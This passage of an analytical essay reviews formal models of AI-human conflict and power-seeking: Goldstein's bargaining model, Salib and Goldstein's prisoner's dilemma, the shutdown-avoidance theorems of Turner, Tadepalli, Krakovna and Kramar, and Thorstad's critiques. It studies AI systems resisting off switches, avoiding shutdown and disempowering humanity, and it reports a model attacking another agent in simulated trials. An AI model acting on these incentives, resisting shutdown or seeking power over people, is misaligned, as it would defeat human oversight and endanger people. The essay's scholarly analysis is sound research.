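One cause is disagreement about who would win. In the example, the AI insists on at least 82 units. If humanity puts its own chance at 30 per cent rather than 10, it insists on at least 30 − 8 = 22, and the two demands add up to 104, more than the 100 available. No deal can satisfy both once humanity puts its chance above 26 per cent. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests of AI systems are a poor guide to military strength, nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and each side may bluff. He also thinks many people will assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so won't see any need to bargain.

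The more stubborn cause is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal exists that both sides prefer to war but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Shifts in power often create such problems. Suppose the two sides will divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. Humanity would win now with probability 0.7, but by next year the AI's chance will have risen to 0.9. At a cost of 8 each,

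humanity's value of fighting now = 0.7 × 200 − 8 = 132

AI's value of fighting now = 0.3 × 200 − 8 = 52

A deal that gave humanity 140 units over the two years and the AI 60 would be better for both. But next year the AI will be able to demand at least 82 of that year's 100. Even if the AI gives up everything this year, humanity can expect at most 100 + 18 = 118, which is less than the 132 it expects from attacking now. So humanity attacks. It would hold back if the AI could commit to taking only 60, but nothing can enforce that promise once the AI is stronger.

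Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts of this kind. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. He therefore proposes that governments cap increases in AI capabilities and invest in measuring them better.

An off switch creates its own commitment problem. An AI system that agrees to have one becomes weaker, so people can then demand more from it. Suppose the switch would cut its chance of winning a fight from 0.9 to 0.5, which would lower its value of fighting from 82 to 42. If it accepted the switch in return for 90 units, it would have to trust people not to reopen the deal and offer it 45, which would still be better for it than fighting. This gives an AI system a reason to resist having an off switch even when it isn't in immediate danger of being switched off, and gives people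 a reason to insist on the switch before they become too weak to demand it.

Some prizes, such as control of a single powerful machine, seem impossible to divide. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too. The two sides could avoid the damage of a war by drawing lots for the machine, but the loser might then fight anyway.

How far a war would go is a separate question, and the most important one for removal. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if the other does. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human armies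 have often used visible boundaries to coordinate, such as coastlines, cities and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and Goldstein thinks a war would be harder to limit with fewer shared boundaries.

Technology might also make promises easier to trust. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that tools for reading a system's internal workings could let AI systems verify each other's commitments. People might use such tools to check an AI system's promises, but the tools would not show the AI that people will keep theirs.

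### Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask whether law could help. They focus on AI systems of "moderate power", which people can't reliably switch off but which can't be sure of defeating humanity. Under current law, such a system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has a strong incentive to prevent this. The system also has the motive that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe, because people use resources that it could use for its own goal.

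In the model, each side can attack or ignore the other. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, although both sides would be better off with peace. In Fearon's example a deal was always possible, but here no deal holds, because either side can gain 2,000 by breaking the peace first. This result depends on attack being easier than defence. If attacking a peaceful opponent earned less than 3,000, peace would also be an equilibrium.

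In this model, a human "attack" includes shutdown, retraining and total control, while an AI "attack" includes any strategy that might stop people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to seek a permanent result, since an opponent that recovers could strike back, but they repeatedly describe that result as disempowering *or* destroying the other. The model therefore gives each side a reason to disempower the other permanently, but a reason to kill only if nothing milder would last.

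Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would be too fragile a remedy. The right gives the AI more when it obeys and people exploit it, and people gain that much less. This outcome is an equilibrium only if the AI gets more than 1,000, since otherwise it would rather attack, and people keep more than 3,000, since otherwise they would rather leave the AI alone, which would tempt it to attack. With 5,000 to divide, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people works. If a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no split would meet both conditions. The AI also has reason to doubt that people will honour a right that takes so much from them.

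They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to destroy the other side would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. But small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for medical research, leave both parties better off, and war would end all future trade. In the table, peace becomes a best reply to peace once trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's payoff of 3,000. With γ at 0.95, 100 units of trade a year are worth 2,000 in total, so anything above 100 a year is enough.

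However, if trade improves only the outcome of mutual peace, mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside mutual peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a reply to Salib and Goldstein, objects more generally that a game with two players and two options each is too simple a model of the situation.

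The proposal also works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may remain true for a long time, even if AI systems surpass people at everything, because of comparative advantage. An AI system's time could become so valuable that the system would do better to buy simple services from people than to perform them itself.

But comparative advantage only shows that trading with people beats ignoring them, and an AI system might also be able to take their resources. Suppose the technician's work is worth 3 units a day to the robot, while the electricity and space she uses would earn it 10. If the robot took her share and lost her work, it would gain 7 units a day. With γ at 0.99, that gain is worth about 700 units in total, so she keeps her share only if the robot would lose more than that by taking it. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems so powerful that they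 would need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Such a system would lose almost nothing by taking her share, and what happened to her would depend on whether its goal gave her any value.

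## How much do results about most goals tell us about an actual agent?

Real systems rarely act optimally, and their goals don't come from shuffling rewards among states. Two papers extend the 2021 theorems to address these problems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals consistent with how an agent behaved in training.

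### Agents that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting θ and produces a choice. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function for a training run or just a number. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in the set X. Roughly, the procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if rearranging the entries of θ can always turn a choice of A into a choice of B. It is n-fold retargetable if every setting that favours A has n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

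- Each one makes B more likely than A.
- Each one is a setting the procedure is allowed to have.
- The rearranged settings are all different, even if they come from different starting points.

Their main theorem then states that, within every orbit,

number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof is the earlier vote count without the assumption of optimality.

Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost catches the player immediately, or the player survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an agent that maximises utility runs into the ghost. Swapping death's utility with either fruit's makes the agent survive, so it survives at two of the three settings. But the procedure need not maximise anything. One that picks an ending at random survives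 two times in three at every setting. Another takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only if the number is 1, so it survives at five settings out of six.

These examples show that the result assumes little about motivation. If a procedure's choice depends only on the utilities of the three endings, and not on which ending is which, then averaged over an orbit it must reach each ending equally often, so it dies a third of the time. This holds for a perfect maximiser, a careless one and an agent that always picks the ending it likes least. "Tends to seek power" therefore describes how choices are spread across settings, and an agent that picks at random can fit this description.

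The result no longer holds if the procedure chooses outcomes based on what they are, regardless of their utility. Turner and Tadepalli's example is a "stubborn" procedure that always chooses death. A robot that obeyed its off switch under every reward function would also be stubborn.

### Better learners in Montezuma's Revenge

Learning algorithms are harder to analyse, because nobody can write down what they will produce for every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They let θ set the reward for each kind of item and ask whether training produces an agent that leaves the first room.

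DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to find the way out of the first room. No choice of rewards makes it leave, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room for its key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two rewards produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms that explore still better to be easier to redirect.

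They infer that progress in reinforcement learning will make power-seeking more common. They think the agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect only because those agents couldn't learn the complicated actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. This is an argument about trends in algorithms, which they label speculation, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

They prove results only about staying alive, keeping options open and, more generally, choosing from the larger of two sets. They label as speculation the claim that unaligned agents of this kind would take power from humanity, and write that their results "do not *prove* that we will build unaligned AI agents" that seek power over the world.

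Since A and B can be any two sets, one could apply the theorem to the technician. A retargetable robot would favour removing the obstructor by three to one if it had no other remedy, and would tend to keep the helper. Dropping the assumption of optimality therefore extends the earlier counts to suboptimal robots without changing which option is favoured.

### A trained agent in a new building

Krakovna and Kramar start from a different gap in the 2021 results, which don't account for how training shapes an agent's goal. It makes little sense to count goals that would have made the agent behave differently in training, so they define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

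They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. Two kinds of goal fit this training: reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose the robot finishes its training and wakes up in a building it has never seen, where it can switch itself off or do something else. Krakovna and Kramar assume that:

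- The robot has learned a goal, which they treat as a reward function.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The robot is far-sighted enough.
- It can't get back to any state it visited in training.

The off state is also new to the robot, which collects that state's reward only once. In the 2021 model, the robot collected it at every step. If r(off) and r(room) are the rewards of the off state and of some room the robot can keep returning to, then

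value of switching off = γ × r(off)

value of using the room ≥ γ × r(room) × V

V is the discounted number of visits the robot can make to the room, which exceeds 1 if γ is high enough. If switching off is optimal, r(off) must therefore be larger than r(room). Swap the two rewards, and the robot can collect the larger one repeatedly in the room, so switching off is no longer optimal. The swap changes only the rewards of states the robot never saw in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also training-compatible. (This is safe if the training building had no door to the new one. If the robot had passed such a door every day, a goal that put a very high reward behind it wouldn't fit the robot's behaviour.)

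With n rooms of this kind, each goal that favours switching off has n counterparts that don't, so the robot avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

The result depends heavily on how the model rewards shutdown. Suppose there are two rooms, each one step away, and γ is 0.9, so V is 10. The theorem guarantees that switching off is best for at most a third of goals. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it is best for one goal in 300, because r(off) has to be more than ten times the reward of either room. But if rewards are uniform between −1 and 0, switching off is best for about 90 per cent of goals, because it prevents further losses. In the 2021 model, the figure is a third in both cases, because every future lasts forever and adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. The newer result therefore relies heavily on the assumption that no reward is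 negative.

The random draw is harder to defend. In CoinRun, an agent learned the wrong goal, but that goal was a simple extension of what it had done before, not an arbitrary assignment of values to each new position on the screen. A robot trained to arrange shelves would probably look for shelves in the new building too, and might well avoid shutdown until it had arranged them. We can predict this from what the robot learned to care about, without counting reassigned rewards. If training had included being switched off, the robot's attitude to shutdown would no longer be a matter of chance either.

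Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns only shutdown. Although the paper's title includes the word "power-seeking", its model contains no other agents, and its results include no conclusion about resources or people.

### Counting sheep

Dreamland, Thorstad's closed network of harmless states, shows how easily such counts can be reversed. Suppose the robot can choose among nine shelf layouts in the storeroom and 991 states in Dreamland, such as counting sheep or goats. If all 1,000 options have independent rewards, the best one is in Dreamland for 99.1 per cent of goals.

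One could accept this prediction, provided the robot can tell the 991 states apart. But teaching agents about Dreamland would be less of a fix than Thorstad suggests, because an agent outside Dreamland might build another one. If the robot could set up its own sheep-counting machine in the workshop, staying out would give it every dream as well as the nine layouts, and the count would again favour staying out. Designers also want agents that do useful work, so they would have to train them to stay out of Dreamland, and the agents' goals would then no longer be typical of the goals counted.

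Alternatively, a sophisticated agent might value all the states in Dreamland about equally. One can still count goals after deciding which differences matter to the agent, though Thorstad thinks this reply abandons the counting argument. Suppose the shelves are in disorder and the robot cares only about how they end up. Entering Dreamland immediately leaves them disordered, while staying out lets the robot choose from nine other arrangements. Entering immediately is then best for one goal in ten, however many kinds of sheep there are. Once the robot has arranged the shelves, it has no reason to stay out unless someone might disturb them.

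Thorstad is right that this reply needs a premise about what agents care about, and the theorems don't supply one. The premise is plausible for shutdown, since a system trained to do things probably cares about differences it can make only while it is running. It is much less clear which differences an agent would care about between a world with people and one without.

### Shuffled rewards

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If the robot values being off at 3 and every room at 2 or less, it switches itself off. Most rearrangements of those numbers would make it stay on, but they don't affect what it does.

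The count might still matter if the robot could easily have ended up with one of the other versions, but Thorstad doubts this too. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two numbers. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the rearrangements instead of half, but this hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal.

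A simple calculation supports him. Suppose training makes an agent accept shutdown with probability q, and otherwise leaves it with a random goal and n places to settle besides the off state. Then

P(agent avoids shutdown) = (1 − q) × n/(n + 1)

If q is 0.9, the probability is 9 per cent with nine other places to settle and just under 10 per cent with a million. Almost everything depends on how reliable the training is. (A one-in-ten chance that a powerful system would resist being switched off might still be alarming.)

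Turner and colleagues can reply that they never offered a forecast. They allow that people may favour some reward functions over others, and they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. With this reply they can defend the theorems against the charge of being false, but they concede Thorstad's point about what the theorems predict.

Turner and Tadepalli offer a better reply. A useful training method must be able to produce agents for many different tasks, and they suggest that different reward settings would instil different goals. The rearranged versions represent other jobs that developers might give the same kind of system, so it matters that most of them favour staying on. This argument works fairly well for shutdown, because most jobs go better if the machine stays on. It works less well for removing people, because developers don't choose jobs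 at random and have strong reasons to avoid those that would go best without people.

Krakovna and Kramar's result offers another answer, since it shuffles rewards only where training hasn't determined them. In Thorstad's example, which also applies here, someone who has learned not to rob people doesn't need separate lessons to disapprove of blackmail. An agent's training may likewise carry over to situations it has never encountered.

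How well results about most goals carry over to an actual agent is an empirical question, and Thorstad's evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. But Masumori and Ikegami found that the same model attacked another agent in most of their trials where there was no food, so its answer to an ethical question is a weak guide to how it would act.

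### Turner's change of mind

Turner (2022) published *Reward is not the optimization target* in the same year as his dissertation. It undermines one route to the dissertation's claim that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. He argues that reward, in the usual kind of training, strengthens whatever computations came before it. The agent doesn't necessarily want reward, just as a person doesn't necessarily become a drug addict just because drugs would be rewarding.

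His example is an AI that could seize the button its trainers use to deliver reward. If pressing the button reinforced the decision to press it, the AI would press it more and more once it started. But it has no reason to start unless training has already reinforced thoughts about obtaining reward. A trained robot might therefore care about tidy shelves and be indifferent to the reward its trainers record.

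If Turner is right that the reward function isn't a trained agent's goal, a theorem about optimal policies for most reward functions doesn't directly describe trained agents. In a 2023 note, he limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. An agent that plans by searching for high-reward futures does aim for reward. The criticism also applies less to Krakovna and Kramar's argument, because they allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward.

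Turner has since become much harsher about his own work, writing that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. He jokingly calls the 2021 paper and the one with Tadepalli irrelevant counting arguments. He now rejects the inference from "most possible networks have this property" to "training will probably produce a network with it". He cites a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible examples, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong.

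The addition example refutes a general rule about counting. It doesn't show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown, because a network can also learn a simple rule that its designers didn't intend, as the CoinRun agent did.

He still thinks the theorems are relevant to a narrower class of systems, those that plan using goals about things represented in their own model of the world. If an agent really does care about diamonds or paperclips in this way, he thinks the results with Tadepalli are informative about its default incentives. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question. He also does not think AI is safe, and his remaining worries include people who deliberately build autonomous systems and give them large-scale projects, misuse by states, and the concentration of power in opaque systems and their owners.

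### Why the doubts matter more for disempowerment

Some reasons to expect shutdown avoidance don't depend on counting goals. A robot has to be running to arrange shelves, whether or not that goal is typical. Ordinary training may strengthen the tendency to avoid shutdown, because an agent that stops early finishes fewer tasks. Designers can train an agent to accept shutdown, but they have to do so deliberately.

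Training usually discourages harm to people, since developers penalise it when they see it. The counts of goals that favour such harm are also less stable. In the example of the obstructor whose key the robot can take, removing her was best for anywhere from 19 to 72 per cent of goals, depending on how the model described her life without the key. If we don't assume that goals are random, we need specific reasons to expect that an agent will want what people hold or see them as a threat, and that it will give their interests too little weight.

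However, an agent can't practise overpowering humanity in training, so a real opportunity to do so would be new to it. This resembles the situation Krakovna and Kramar describe, where training leaves part of the agent's goal open. Their swap wouldn't show that most such goals favour removing people, because both removing people and keeping them alive lead to many possible end states. If the two options led to equal numbers of end states, as in the bystander's case, a random goal would favour removal half the time, which is still worrying.

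That figure assumes that what the agent learned about people has no bearing on the new situation. The risk could be far lower if the agent's concern for people carries over, or far higher if it learned only to behave well while people could stop it. An agent's record in training is least informative when it has a chance at near-absolute power, which is also where Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive.
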